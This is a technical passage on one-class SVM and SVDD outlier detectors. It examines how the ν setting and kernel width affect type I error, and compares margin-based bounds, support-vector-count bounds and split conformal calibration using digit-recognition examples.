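This can happen even when the kernel width is far from zero. If 1,000 training points are all at least six kernel widths apart, the similarity between any two is below 0.00000002. The detector then accepts a new input only if it lies within about a hundredth of a kernel width of some training point.

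Even a moderate width can fail in a similar way if different inputs all have about the same similarity c to one another. Equal weights are again the best choice, and every training point scores c + (1 − c)/n, while a new input scores only c. Data with a very large number of independent features come close to this case because the distances between inputs become nearly equal. Scikit-learn's default width keeps the typical similarity near 0.14 regardless of the number of features, but this does not prevent the failure if the number of features grows while n does not.

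A useful bound on the type I error therefore cannot depend on ν and n alone, because it would have to hold for every kernel width, including those at which the detector rejects every new input. It must also depend on a quantity that changes at those widths. The margin is one candidate, since it falls to 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 points.

Shrinking the kernel width is harmless if the training set grows fast enough to fill the gaps, so a width that is much too small for a thousand points may suit a million. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, study the case where n goes to infinity and the width of the Gaussian kernel goes to zero, with the strength of regularisation held fixed. According to Thomas and colleagues' summary of the result, a well-calibrated width lets the detector recover the regions where the density of the data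 exceeds a given level.

Thomas and colleagues found that setting ν to the target rate worked poorly at ordinary sample sizes. They drew 1,000 points from two round clusters in the plane and tried to estimate the smallest region that holds 95% of the distribution. With ν = 5%, no kernel width gave a good approximation, and the estimated region tended to overfit even at the best width, which they chose using the true region. They measured the area where the estimated and true regions disagree, which counts mistakes in both directions, so the experiment does not isolate the type I error.

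### The digit experiments

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues reported rejection rates on both training and test data when they introduced the method. They used 16-by-16-pixel grey images of handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had scanned from envelopes, with 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. They trained a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel on the zeros alone, so zeros were the normal inputs and the other nine digits were abnormal.

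| | ν = 5% | ν = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Training zeros rejected | 4% | 49% |
| Training zeros that are support vectors | 6% | 50% |
| Test zeros rejected | 9% | 56% |
| Other test digits accepted | 7% | 0% |

The first two rows agree with the ν-property. There are 1,194 zeros in the training data, so at ν = 5% the detector can reject at most 59 of them and must have at least 60 support vectors. At the same setting, however, it rejected 9% of the test zeros, which is nearly twice ν and more than twice the rejection rate on the training zeros.

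Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 9% rejection rate at ν = 5%. If the true type I error were 5%, the detector would reject about 18 of the 359 zeros in the test data, give or take 4, but it rejected about 32. The evidence is weaker at ν = 50%, where the 56% rejection rate is only a little over two standard errors above the setting.

The way the data were split may explain part of the gap, because the postal test images have a reputation for being difficult. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that a non-negligible fraction of the postal digits look unrecognisable to humans. If the test set has more of these, the detector would reject more test zeros than training zeros even without overfitting.

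The number of images of each digit gives no sign that the data were divided unevenly between the training and test sets. Zeros make up 16.4% of the training images and 17.9% of the test images, and a random split would produce differences at least as large across the ten digits about one time in five. But these counts don't measure whether the test zeros are harder to read. Pooling all 1,553 zeros, splitting them at random many times and retraining on each split would test this directly. Without that test, the 9% is good evidence that ν can badly understate the rejection rate on new data in practice, but weaker evidence about how much of the excess comes from the training procedure.

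Raising ν from 5% to 50% reduced the type II error (the share of other digits accepted) from 7% to 0%, but the detector then rejected more than half of the genuine zeros.

In their 2001 journal paper, Schölkopf and colleagues varied ν over a wider range, this time training on the 2,007 test images with all ten digits together. The last column is the share of training points that are support vectors exactly on the boundary, which is the difference between the previous two columns.

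| ν | Training points rejected | Support vectors | On the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 3.8% |

At ν = 5%, the method may reject up to 100 of the 2,007 images but rejects only about 28, or 1.4%. About 185 others lie exactly on the boundary. The rejection rate was much closer to ν for the zeros, where only about 2% of the points were on the boundary at the same ν. Images of ten different digits probably resemble one another less than zeros do, so more of them are needed to define the boundary. A low training rejection rate can therefore be a warning sign, even though it looks better than the rate the user asked for. Here it is low because the boundary has adapted to individual training points, as in the collapse.

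### What ν and the kernel width control

The setting ν limits the weight that any one training point can have, and through that limit it controls the training rejection rate. It also changes the score, because each value of ν defines a new optimisation problem with its own w. Thomas and colleagues point out that the resulting regions are not guaranteed to be nested. Raising ν from 5% to 10% to reject more inputs can therefore make the detector accept some that it previously rejected. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by fixing ν at 0.4, which determines the score, and adjusting only the threshold, using held-out data.

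The kernel width controls how closely the boundary can follow individual points. When the width is very large, squared distances in feature space become proportional to squared distances between the original inputs, so the region approaches an ordinary ball around the data. With two features, the edge of that ball is a circle, which usually passes through at most three data points. With 1,000 points and ν = 5%, the detector then rejects between 47 and 50 of them. The type I error is also close to 5%, because such a simple region is unlikely to overfit much. However, the region is crude, and for the two clusters of Thomas and colleagues it would include the empty space between them.

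As the kernel width shrinks, the accepted region splits into one part for each of the two clusters, then into small areas around single training points. The type I error can rise from about 5% to 100%, even though the detector never rejects more than 5% of the training points. The width also affects which abnormal inputs the detector catches, so a user cannot choose the widest kernel just to keep the type I error near ν.

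## What does the margin guarantee about new normal inputs?

A bound on the type I error can depend on the margin because the margin limits how closely a detector can fit its training points. The classical bounds count the possible detectors, treating those with nearly equal scores as the same. Dividing both w and ρ by ‖w‖ simplifies the formulas without changing any decision. After this rescaling, w has length 1 and the threshold equals the margin, written r below. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) also has length 1, so all scores lie between 0 and 1.

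### Counting detectors

Infinitely many vectors w have length 1, but many of them give almost the same scores on a given sample. A finite list of functions covers them all to within γ if, for every w, some function on the list differs from the score given by w by at most γ at every sample point. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list for whichever sample of a given size needs the most functions.

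A simple procedure gives an upper limit on the covering number. It builds an imitation v of the vector w, starting from v = 0:

1. Look for a sample point xᵢ at which the scores of v and w differ by more than γ. If there is none, stop.
2. If v scores too low at xᵢ, add γφ(xᵢ) to v. If it scores too high, subtract γφ(xᵢ).
3. Return to step 1.

Each correction changes the squared distance ‖w − v‖² by γ² − 2γ|⟨w − v, φ(xᵢ)⟩|. The inner product is larger than γ in absolute value, so the squared distance falls by more than γ². It starts at ‖w‖² = 1 and cannot become negative, so the procedure stops after fewer than 1/γ² corrections.

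With 20,000 sample points there are 40,000 possible corrections, one addition and one subtraction for each point. If γ is 0.1, the procedure makes at most 99 corrections, and their order does not affect the result, so there are about 2⁹⁹⁶ possible imitations. The bounds depend on this number only through its base-2 logarithm, which is about 996.

If w had length Λ instead of 1, the limit on the number of corrections would be Λ²/γ². Halving Λ therefore cuts this limit to a quarter, and far fewer functions are needed to approximate the whole class. The argument does not depend on the dimension of the feature space, so it works even for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space is infinite-dimensional.

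### The bound without slack

Suppose that every training point scores at least θ + γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

P(score < θ − γ) ≤ (2/n)(k + log₂(2n/δ))

where k is the logarithm to base 2 of the covering number for 2n points, rounded up. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size:

1. Suppose that some detector fits the training sample as required, but that new normal inputs score below θ − γ with probability greater than ε. In a second sample of n normal inputs, at least εn/2 would then probably score that low.
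2. Replace the detector's score by the function on the list that imitates it to within γ on all 2n points. This function is at least θ on the whole training sample and below θ on at least εn/2 points of the second sample.
3. Pair each training point with a point of the second sample and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All 2n points come from the same distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities. For one fixed function, the chance that every low-scoring point lands in the second sample is at most 2 to the power −εn/2.
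4. There are at most 2ᵏ functions on the list, and step 1 costs a further factor of 2. The total probability of failure is therefore at most 2 · 2ᵏ · 2^(−εn/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives (2/n)(k + log₂(2/δ)).

Step 4 needs the covering number because probabilities can't be added up over infinitely many detectors. The extra factor of n inside the logarithm in the stated bound accounts for choices that depend on the data. For instance, a user who fixes γ in advance can choose θ after training from a list of n values.

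### The bound covers a larger region

When a detector is trained without slack, every training point scores at least the threshold r. If θ + γ = r, the left-hand side of the bound becomes P(score < r − 2γ). The bound therefore limits how often new normal inputs fall outside a region that is larger than the one the algorithm returns and has a boundary closer to the origin.

In the five-point example, the detector without slack has a margin of 0.71 and accepts the arc from −10° to 80°. With γ = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.51 and the arc widens from 90° to 119°, running from about −25° to 95°.

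Any bound based only on the margin and n needs this enlargement. In the earlier example, where all inputs have the same similarity c to one another, setting c to 0.25 and n to 10,000 gives a large margin of about 0.5. Yet at the threshold the algorithm returns, the detector rejects every new normal input, so the type I error is 100%. Lowering the threshold by only 0.00015 would make the detector accept all of them, reducing the error to 0%.

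The guarantee therefore applies to the detector in use only if the user lowers its threshold by 2γ, which makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. Scores under a Gaussian kernel are never negative, so if 2γ is at least r, the enlarged region contains every possible input and the guarantee is trivial.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, k is 996 and log₂(2n/δ) is 18.6, so the bound is (2/10,000) × 1,014.6, or about 20%. The bound is informative because it is below 1, but it is weak for a detector that rejects none of its training points and whose threshold the user has lowered by 0.2.

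The figure also depends heavily on the covering argument. The bound exceeds 100% whenever k is above n/2, which is 5,000 here, so a covering bound with a constant about five times larger would guarantee nothing. General-purpose covering bounds often have constants larger than that.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values, again with 95% confidence.

| Threshold lowered by 2γ | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | Clusters at which the guarantee is empty |
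|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Above 100% | 65% | 9.1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | Above 100% | 20% | 2.7% | 25 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 6 or 7 |

The last column applies to normal data that form tight clusters many kernel widths apart. In feature space, K such clusters lie in K directions at nearly right angles to one another, and the largest margin separating them all from the origin is about 1/√K. With 25 clusters the margin is about 0.2, so lowering the threshold by 0.2 makes the detector accept nearly everything. When normal data are varied, the user therefore has to use rows nearer the top of the table, where the bound needs many more training points.

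The collapse under a very narrow kernel is the extreme case, because each training point is then its own cluster and the margin is 1/√n. γ must be below 1/(2√n) to leave any threshold above zero. The procedure may then need up to 4n corrections, and k is far above n/2, so the bound gives no guarantee. This is correct, because the detector rejects every new normal input.

### The bound with slack

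In practice users train with slack, so some training points score below r. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved a bound for this case. Let D be the total shortfall, which is the sum of the slack variables after division by ‖w‖. For continuous data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(score < r − γ) ≤ (2/n)(k₁ + k₂ + 2 + log₂(n²/(2δ)))

k₂ = (2D/γ) log₂(e((2n − 1)γ/(2D) + 1))

The terms have separate jobs:

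- k₁ is the logarithm of the covering number for w, as before, but at the finer accuracy of γ/4. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ².
- k₂ is the price of the slack. It grows with the total shortfall, so one training point far outside the region can cost as much as many that are only just outside.
- The 2 allows for rounding.
- The last logarithm contains the confidence level and pays for quantities chosen after seeing the data.

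The proof raises the score of each training point by its shortfall. Every training point then reaches r, so the argument without slack applies to the raised scores. If the data are continuous, a new input never coincides exactly with a training point, so its score is unchanged. However, the list of functions must now also approximate every possible pattern of increases. The proof measures the increases in units of γ/2, and k₂ counts the ways to distribute 2D/γ units over 2n points.

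Suppose a detector trained on 10,000 points has a margin of 0.6 and rejects 500 of them, with an average shortfall of 0.05. The total shortfall D is then 25. If the user lowers the threshold by γ = 0.4, to 0.2, then k₁ = 996 and k₂ = 1,097, and the bound on wrongly rejected normal inputs is 42%. By comparison, at most 62 of the training points (0.6%) can fall that far below the margin, since 63 of them would have a total shortfall above 25.

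More data would not remove the gap. If the average shortfall per training point stays fixed, k₂ grows in proportion to n, so the bound approaches about 22% as n grows, while the true probability in this example tends to at most 0.6%.

Much of this looseness comes from the method of proof. Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs, has since become a standard tool for margin bounds. For r and γ fixed in advance, it gives

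P(score < r − γ) ≤ D/(nγ) + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The first term is the average shortfall divided by γ, which is an upper bound on the share of training points that fall more than γ short. The other two account for the difference between the sample and the distribution, and both vanish as n grows. Using the data to choose r from 10,000 values changes 1/δ to 10,000/δ. With that change, the terms in the same example are 0.6%, 5.0% and 2.5%, so the bound is about 8% instead of 42%. Without slack, and with the threshold lowered by 0.2, the bound is about 12% instead of 20%. These bounds are still for the enlarged region.

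The enlargement is easy to overlook when citing the result. The bound with slack is Theorem 7 in the 2001 article and Theorem 8.6 in the 2002 textbook by Schölkopf and Smola. In *A Powerful Chi-Square Specification Test with Support Vectors*, Li and Song (2025) use a one-class SVM to test whether a regression model has the right form. The SVM finds the direction in feature space along which the model's errors stand out most, and they cite the textbook version of the bound to argue that a larger margin gives a more powerful test. But they write the bound for scores below ρ, the threshold that the algorithm returns, where the theorem gives no guarantee. This weakens their argument about power but does not affect how often the test rejects a correct model, because they run the test on data kept out of training.

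### How the bound scales with the margin

To their knowledge, Suk and Kpotufe write, Theorem 7 was the only earlier finite-sample bound for the one-class SVM with slack that holds with high probability. They summarise its size, leaving out constants and logarithms, as

ν/r + 1/(r²n)

Here r is the largest margin with which a flat surface could separate every possible normal input from the origin, without slack. Both terms follow from the full bound if the user lowers the threshold by a fixed fraction of the margin, say half, so that γ is proportional to r:

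- The covering term k₁ is roughly proportional to 1/γ², and dividing by n gives 1/(r²n).
- At most νn training points have any shortfall, and no shortfall exceeds 1. D is therefore at most νn, and dividing D/γ by n gives ν/r.

For a Gaussian kernel, the second step gives a looser bound than necessary. Scores are never negative, so no shortfall can exceed the detector's margin. The slack term is therefore of order ν instead of ν/r, up to logarithmic factors.

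The summary is useful for comparing settings, but it is not a guarantee. With ν = 5%, r = 0.6 and n = 10,000, it gives 8.4%, while the full bound in the example above is 42%. At these values ν/r is about 300 times as large as 1/(r²n), so more data would hardly reduce the 8.4%. To reduce it, a user would have to lower ν or widen the kernel.

The margin r in this summary is also unknown, because it depends on unseen normal inputs. Suk and Kpotufe assume that it is at least 1/2 in analysing their own variant of the method, whose guarantee also needs a slightly lowered threshold. The assumption holds if no two normal inputs are more than about 1.18 kernel widths apart, because every pair then has a similarity of at least 1/2. For most data, this requires a wide kernel. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two tight clusters far apart still have a margin of about 0.71.

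### Why maximise the margin at all?

Schölkopf and his co-authors regarded their bounds as a sanity check on the method, not a practical way to choose its settings. They also acknowledged that γ is not connected to the margin the algorithm achieves. The training problem does not include γ, and the theorem holds for any positive value, so a user who trains a detector with a large margin still has to decide how far to lower the threshold.

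Their argument for a large margin is based on the covering number. Before the division by ‖w‖, the covering term depends on γ/‖w‖, so a smaller ‖w‖ gives a tighter bound for a given γ. If the user lowers ρ by a fixed proportion, γ/‖w‖ is proportional to the margin ρ/‖w‖. So among detectors with the same kernel and the same total shortfall relative to the margin, the one with the largest margin has the best guarantee.

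The argument does not extend to comparisons between kernels, because widening the kernel raises the margin without improving the detector. Suppose all the training points lie within 1.5 units of a centre, the kernel width is 10, and w points at the image of the centre in feature space. The margin is then at least 0.989, close to the maximum of 1. Lowering a threshold of 0.989 by 0.2 extends the accepted region to 6.9 units from the centre, more than four times as far as any training point. With ten features, the region's volume is about four million times that of the ball that holds the data.

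## Can the number of support vectors certify the rejection rate?

The margin bounds apply to a larger region than the one the detector uses, and they need many training points when normal data are varied. Counting support vectors gives a guarantee for the trained region itself, and this guarantee is often much tighter.

### Leaving out one point at a time

Suppose a user trains a detector on n + 1 normal points, removes one, retrains on the other n, and checks whether the new detector accepts the removed point. If that point had weight zero, the remaining weights still sum to 1 and satisfy every optimality condition. The detector therefore stays the same and accepts the point, so only a support vector can be rejected in this check.

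The missing point is an independent draw from P₀, so for the retrained detector it is equivalent to a new normal input. Averaging over training samples gives

E[type I error with n points] ≤ E[number of support vectors among n + 1 points] / (n + 1)

The argument holds only if the cap on the weights, which is also the penalty per unit of each point's slack, stays the same when the point is removed. In the five-point example, removing the point at 10° while keeping ν at 0.5 raises the cap from 0.4 to 0.5 and turns w from 26° to 35°.

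The three support vectors are −10°, 0° and 80°. If any one of them is left out, the retrained detector rejects it. The leave-one-out rejection rate is therefore 60%, the same as the share of support vectors. A left-out point that the retrained detector accepts can be added back with weight zero, so it is not a support vector. With continuous data and a unique solution, the bound on the average is thus an equality.

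But it still bounds only the average type I error. If the expected share of support vectors is 5%, Markov's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that a particular detector's type I error is at most 100%.

### Limits for a particular detector

*Scenario optimization with relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2020) proves a much stronger result for convex optimisation problems in which each data point imposes one constraint and the solution may violate constraints for a penalty. SVDD has this form when the squared radius is treated as the variable.

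Let s be the number of training points on or outside the boundary. For continuous data, these are the support vectors. With probability at least 1 − β over the training sample, the type I error lies between two limits that depend only on s, n and β. For s below n, the limits come from this equation in t, where (i choose s) is the number of ways to pick s items out of i:

(n choose s) tⁿ⁻ˢ − (β/(2n)) Σᵢ (i choose s) tⁱ⁻ˢ − (β/(6n)) Σⱼ (j choose s) tʲ⁻ˢ = 0

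Here i runs from s to n − 1 and j from n + 1 to 4n. The equation has exactly two non-negative solutions. The upper limit is 1 minus the smaller solution, and the lower limit is 1 minus the larger one, or zero if that is negative. If s = n, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit comes from a similar equation, 1 = (β/(6n)) Σⱼ (j choose n) tʲ⁻ⁿ.

For n = 2,000 and β = 10⁻⁴, or 99.99% confidence, the limits are:

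| Points on or outside the boundary, s | s/n | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 400 | 20% | 15.7% | 24.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

The last row includes the failure that occurs with a very narrow kernel, where every training point lies on the boundary. The upper limit of 100% is useless as a guarantee, but this failure can be detected from the number of support vectors and not from the training rejection rate.

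*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) supplies code that finds the solutions by bisection, because the binomial coefficients are too large for naive computation. A user can also check the solutions by hand with a close approximation. If v is the upper limit, then nv times the probability of exactly s successes in n independent trials, each with success probability v, is about β/2. For s = 100 and v = 7.7%, nv is 154 and the probability is about 3 in ten million, so the product is about 0.00005, which matches β/2. The lower limit satisfies the same approximate relation, with β/6 in place of β/2.

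Raising the confidence level increases the upper limit only slightly. For s = 100, the limit is 6.8% at 95% confidence, 7.7% at 99.99% and 8.8% at 99.999999%. A user with 2,000 training points who wants a type I error of at most 5% with 95% confidence needs s to be at most about 70. Since s is at least νn, ν can be at most about 3.5%, and must be lower if many points lie exactly on the boundary. If the user tries several settings and picks one afterwards, the failure probabilities add up, so ten settings at β = 10⁻⁴ leave 99.9% confidence.

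This bound can be tighter than the margin bounds. In the earlier example with slack, the detector rejected 500 of its 10,000 training points, and the two margin bounds were 42% and about 8%, both for an enlarged region. If another 100 points lie on the boundary, there are s = 600 support vectors, and the type I error of the detector as trained is at most 6.9% with the same 95% confidence. For a Gaussian kernel, this adds a second high-probability bound to Schölkopf's, which was the only one Suk and Kpotufe knew of.

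Campi and Garatti tested their limits on support vector regression. They fitted a band around a noisy curve 200 times, each time to 2,000 fresh points, and used 10,000 further points to estimate how often a new point falls outside the band. All 200 estimates fell within the limits and covered much of the range between them. In 2023 they ran a similar test on the convex hull of 1,000 points in three dimensions. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the points, and it is closer to a one-class detector than the band is. Normally distributed points and points spread evenly through a cube gave very different rejection rates, but both sets of results fell within the limits.

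### How fast the limits close in

For large samples, both limits approach s/n. The 2020 paper bounds their distance from it by

K(√s ln(1/β) + √s ln s + 1)/n

where K is an unspecified constant. If s/n stays fixed as n grows, this distance shrinks roughly as ln n/√n. The 2023 paper improves the rate to √(ln n)/√n and gives explicit constants, but its formula is meant to show the rate. For s = 100 and n = 2,000 at 99.99% confidence, the formula gives an upper limit of 14.7%, nearly twice the value from solving the equation.

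Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, remove the logarithm and reach 1/√n, the rate for estimating the probability of a fixed event. The uncertainty therefore shrinks at the same rate even when the region is learned from the same data. However, the construction behind their proof gives a weaker bound in the same example, 23%, and they acknowledge that the older choice is usually better for moderate n.

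### What the training rejection rate leaves out

The ratio s/n is the training rejection rate plus the share of training points exactly on the boundary. That share measures how far the region has adapted to the sample, and the training rejection rate alone does not include it.

In an extreme example from Garatti and Campi, normal inputs are spread evenly around a circle and a detector accepts the convex hull of its training points. The detector accepts every training point but rejects every new normal input. Every training point is a corner of the hull, so s = n, which correctly indicates a high rejection rate.

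In milder cases the share of points on the boundary shrinks toward zero as n grows, but this can be slow. If the data fill a disc evenly, the number of corners of the hull grows as the cube root of n. In a four-dimensional ball it grows as n to the power 3/5, so ten times as much data reduces the share of points on the boundary by a factor of only 2.5.

Schölkopf's experiment on 2,007 images of all ten digits shows how much the boundary points can matter for a one-class SVM. The last column below gives the limits at 99.99% confidence, calculated from the published shares of support vectors.

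| ν | Training points rejected | On or outside the boundary | Limits on the type I error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% to 13.6% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.5% to 14.3% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 10.1% to 17.8% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 18.1% to 27.5% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 45.4% to 56.9% |

In the first three rows, even the lower limit is above ν. At ν = 5%, the detector would almost certainly reject more than 7% of new images from the same source. Lowering ν from 5% to 1% would barely help, because most of the support vectors lie on the boundary.

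In the earlier experiment on zeros alone, the detector rejected 9% of the test zeros at ν = 5%. About 6% of the training zeros were support vectors, which puts the limits at roughly 3% and 10%, so the 9% is compatible with the guarantee. But because 9% is well above 6%, adaptation to the training data probably explains only part of the excess over ν.

### Does the one-class SVM meet the assumptions?

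Campi and Garatti state their result for SVDD. Besides independent data, it needs a solution to exist for every number of points m, from zero upwards, with the price of slack held fixed. The one-class SVM in its ν form does not meet this condition. Suppose that the price is 1/(νn) but there are only m points. Setting w = 0 and raising ρ gives the objective

−ρ + mρ/(νn) = −(1 − m/(νn))ρ

If the number of points m is less than νn, the objective falls without limit as ρ grows, so the minimization has no solution. With n = 2,000 and ν = 5%, this happens whenever there are fewer than 100 points. Training on all 2,000 points does have a solution, but the proof also uses the smaller problems.

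SVDD avoids the difficulty because a squared radius cannot be negative. With too few points, it returns a ball of radius zero, which is a solution but useless as a detector. The limits also apply to the one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, where the two methods accept the same region, but they do not apply with a linear kernel on inputs of different lengths.

The solution must also be unique. The ball's centre is always unique, but more than one radius can be optimal when νn is a whole number. In that case, Campi and Garatti choose the smallest radius, which corresponds to the highest threshold ρ. LIBSVM's midpoint rule accepts a slightly larger region. If the user counts s at the smallest radius, the upper limit still holds for that region, but the lower limit may not.

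The last assumption is that no sphere in feature space has positive probability. Taken literally, this excludes every Gaussian kernel, because all the points φ(x) lie on the unit sphere around the origin. But the proof needs the condition only for balls that training can return. None of these is centred on the origin, because the centre is a weighted average of vectors less than 90° apart. If the data have a density, a new input falls exactly on the boundary of any such ball with probability zero.

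The assumption fails for data with only a few possible values. For the earlier sensor that reads only 0 or 1, s = n at ν = 5%, so the lower limit is close to 100% even though the type I error is 0%.

The upper limit still holds there, although a limit of 100% is uninformative. The 2023 theory's upper limit requires no assumption about the distribution. The theory treats the s points as a compressed version of the training set and requires that deleting any of the other points leave the compressed set unchanged. One-class SVMs meet this requirement because the other points are strictly inside the region and have weight zero. The theory also applies directly to the ν form, with any kernel, under the convention that a detector with fewer than νn training points rejects everything. For s = 100 and n = 2,000, the upper limit is 7.6%, slightly below the 7.7% from the two-sided result.

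### Normal inputs that arrive perturbed

A normal input may reach the detector in altered form. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) describes an SVDD detector that learns what traffic warning signs look like from indoor photographs, and then has to recognise a sign in the street with a sticker on it.

Their extension asks the user to state, for each input, a region of possible perturbed versions, such as everything within a distance r. The quantity to bound is the probability that a new normal input has at least one version in its region that the detector rejects. For a detector trained in the ordinary way, the count s is replaced by the *adversarial complexity*, the number of training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

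- The point itself is on or outside the boundary.
- The detector rejects at least one version of the point in its region.

The same equation then gives the lower and upper limits. The user can repeat the count for larger and larger regions without retraining the detector.

A user can also train on a finite set of perturbed copies of each point. The count then includes every point with at least one copy on or outside the boundary. If some copies fall outside the stated region, only the upper limit still holds.

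Checking every perturbed version is difficult with a Gaussian kernel, because finding the lowest score in a region is not a convex problem. Campi and colleagues suggest testing a grid of versions, which is only approximate. A simpler method is to count every training point with a score up to ρ + ‖w‖r/σ, because moving an input by r moves φ(x) by at most r/σ and so changes the score by at most ‖w‖r/σ. This count can overstate the adversarial complexity but never understate it, so the upper limit still holds. If 100 of 2,000 training points lie on or outside the boundary and another 300 have scores above ρ but within ‖w‖r/σ of it, the upper limit rises from 7.7% to 24.7%.

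Campi and colleagues name the one-class SVM and SVDD as applications but do not test either. Their experiments on perturbed inputs concern regression. In one, they predicted the lift of a small NASA test aircraft during a stall, using 1,350 measurements from 12 flights. Without perturbations, s was 16 and the limits were 0.3% and 3.2%. Of other measurements from the same flights, 1.4% fell outside the predicted band.

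With regions wide enough to cover typical differences between flights, the count rose to 108 and the limits rose to 4.8% and 12.0%. Four further flights gave an estimate of 7.6%, which is rough because it is just four times the observed error rate. Training on perturbed copies widened the band by 18% and cut the upper limit to 2.9%. These results support the method for regression, but they do not show how large the counts would be for a one-class SVM on images.

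### Normal inputs from a different distribution

The same count gives a bound when the normal inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from the training data. The user must state a limit μ on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. For any distance R chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − β,

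type I error in deployment ≤ upper limit for perturbations up to R + μ/R

Here the type I error is measured on the new distribution of normal inputs. The proof pairs each deployment input with one from the training distribution, so that the average distance is at most μ, or arbitrarily close to μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In every other pair, the deployment input is a perturbation of the training input within distance R, which the adversarial count already covers.

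A larger R reduces μ/R but brings more training points into the count. The user can try several values of R and take the best result, dividing β by the number of values tried.

Campi and colleagues illustrate this bound with convex hulls, which are one-class regions but not one-class SVMs. They drew 500 points uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and set μ to 0.001. The best of 30 values of R gave a bound of 20.9% at 99.9% confidence. They constructed two shifted distributions within the allowed distance, and the hull rejected 7.2% and 11.8% of normal inputs under them. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and the hull rejected 2.6% and 3.7%. In both cases, the bound was less than twice the higher rejection rate.

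Both examples assume very small shifts. Keeping μ/R at 5% requires R to be 20 times μ, the permitted average shift, so the count includes every training point that a move of length R could push out of the region. The training data also cannot confirm the assumed value of μ. Estimating it requires normal inputs from deployment, and a user who has those can measure the detector's rejection rate on them directly.

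## Can held-out normal data give a tighter guarantee?

A user can keep some normal data out of training, then use it to measure the rejection rate directly and set the threshold. The resulting guarantee holds for any kernel, any ν and any number of support vectors, and the user can choose the type I error in advance. In the experiment on images of all ten digits, the type I error was almost certainly above 5% even with ν = 1%. Lowering the threshold, by an amount chosen using held-out images, could have reduced the error further.

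### The conformal p-value

The standard procedure is split conformal calibration:

1. Split the normal data at random into a training part and a calibration set of m points.
2. Train the one-class SVM on the training part alone. This fixes w, and with it the score of every possible input. The threshold ρ from training plays no further role.
3. Score the m calibration points.
4. For a new input x, compute the conformal p-value:

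p(x) = (1 + number of calibration points that score no higher than x) / (m + 1)

5. Reject x if p(x) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration points and α = 5%, an input that scores higher than only three of the points has a p-value of 4/100, so the detector rejects it. An input that scores higher than five of them has a p-value of 6/100, so the detector accepts it.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the validity of such p-values "almost obvious", and the proof is indeed short. Suppose that x is normal. Training used neither x nor the calibration points, so their m + 1 scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, x is equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Its p-value is its rank divided by m + 1, so the detector rejects x when the rank is at most α(m + 1). There are ⌊α(m + 1)⌋ such ranks (⌊·⌋ means rounding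 down), each with probability 1/(m + 1), so

P(reject x) = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋ / (m + 1) ≤ α

A tie with a calibration point can only raise the p-value, which makes rejection less likely.

The argument does not depend on how the score was produced, so it holds even if the kernel width is badly chosen. It requires the 1 in the numerator, which counts x itself. Without it, any input that scored below the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and one normal input in m + 1 scores that low. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a detector at α = 5% needs at least 19 calibration points to reject anything.

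### From the average to the detector in use

This proof bounds only the average type I error. How far a particular detector's error varies around that average is easy to calculate.

Rejecting when p(x) ≤ α is the same as rejecting every score below the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋. Now replace each score by the probability that a new normal input scores lower. If scores are continuous, this turns the calibration scores into m independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the type I error is the k-th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution, with

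mean = k/(m + 1)
variance = k(m + 1 − k) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For m = 1,000 and α = 5%, k is 50. Across calibration sets, the type I error has a mean of 4.995% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. It is between 3.9% and 6.2% for about nine calibration sets in ten, and above 5% for 48% of all sets.

A user who wants at most 5% with 95% confidence has to choose a smaller k. The type I error exceeds α exactly when fewer than k of the m uniform draws fall below α, so

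P(type I error > α) = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k − 1)

With 1,000 calibration points, this probability is 4.3% for k = 39 and 6.0% for k = 40. The threshold is therefore the 39th smallest score, and the detector rejects 3.9% of normal inputs on average.

| Calibration points m | k for an average of at most 5% | Standard deviation at that k | k for at most 5% with 95% confidence | Average type I error at the stricter k |
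|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 2.8 points | 1 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 points | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 39 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 464 | 4.6% |

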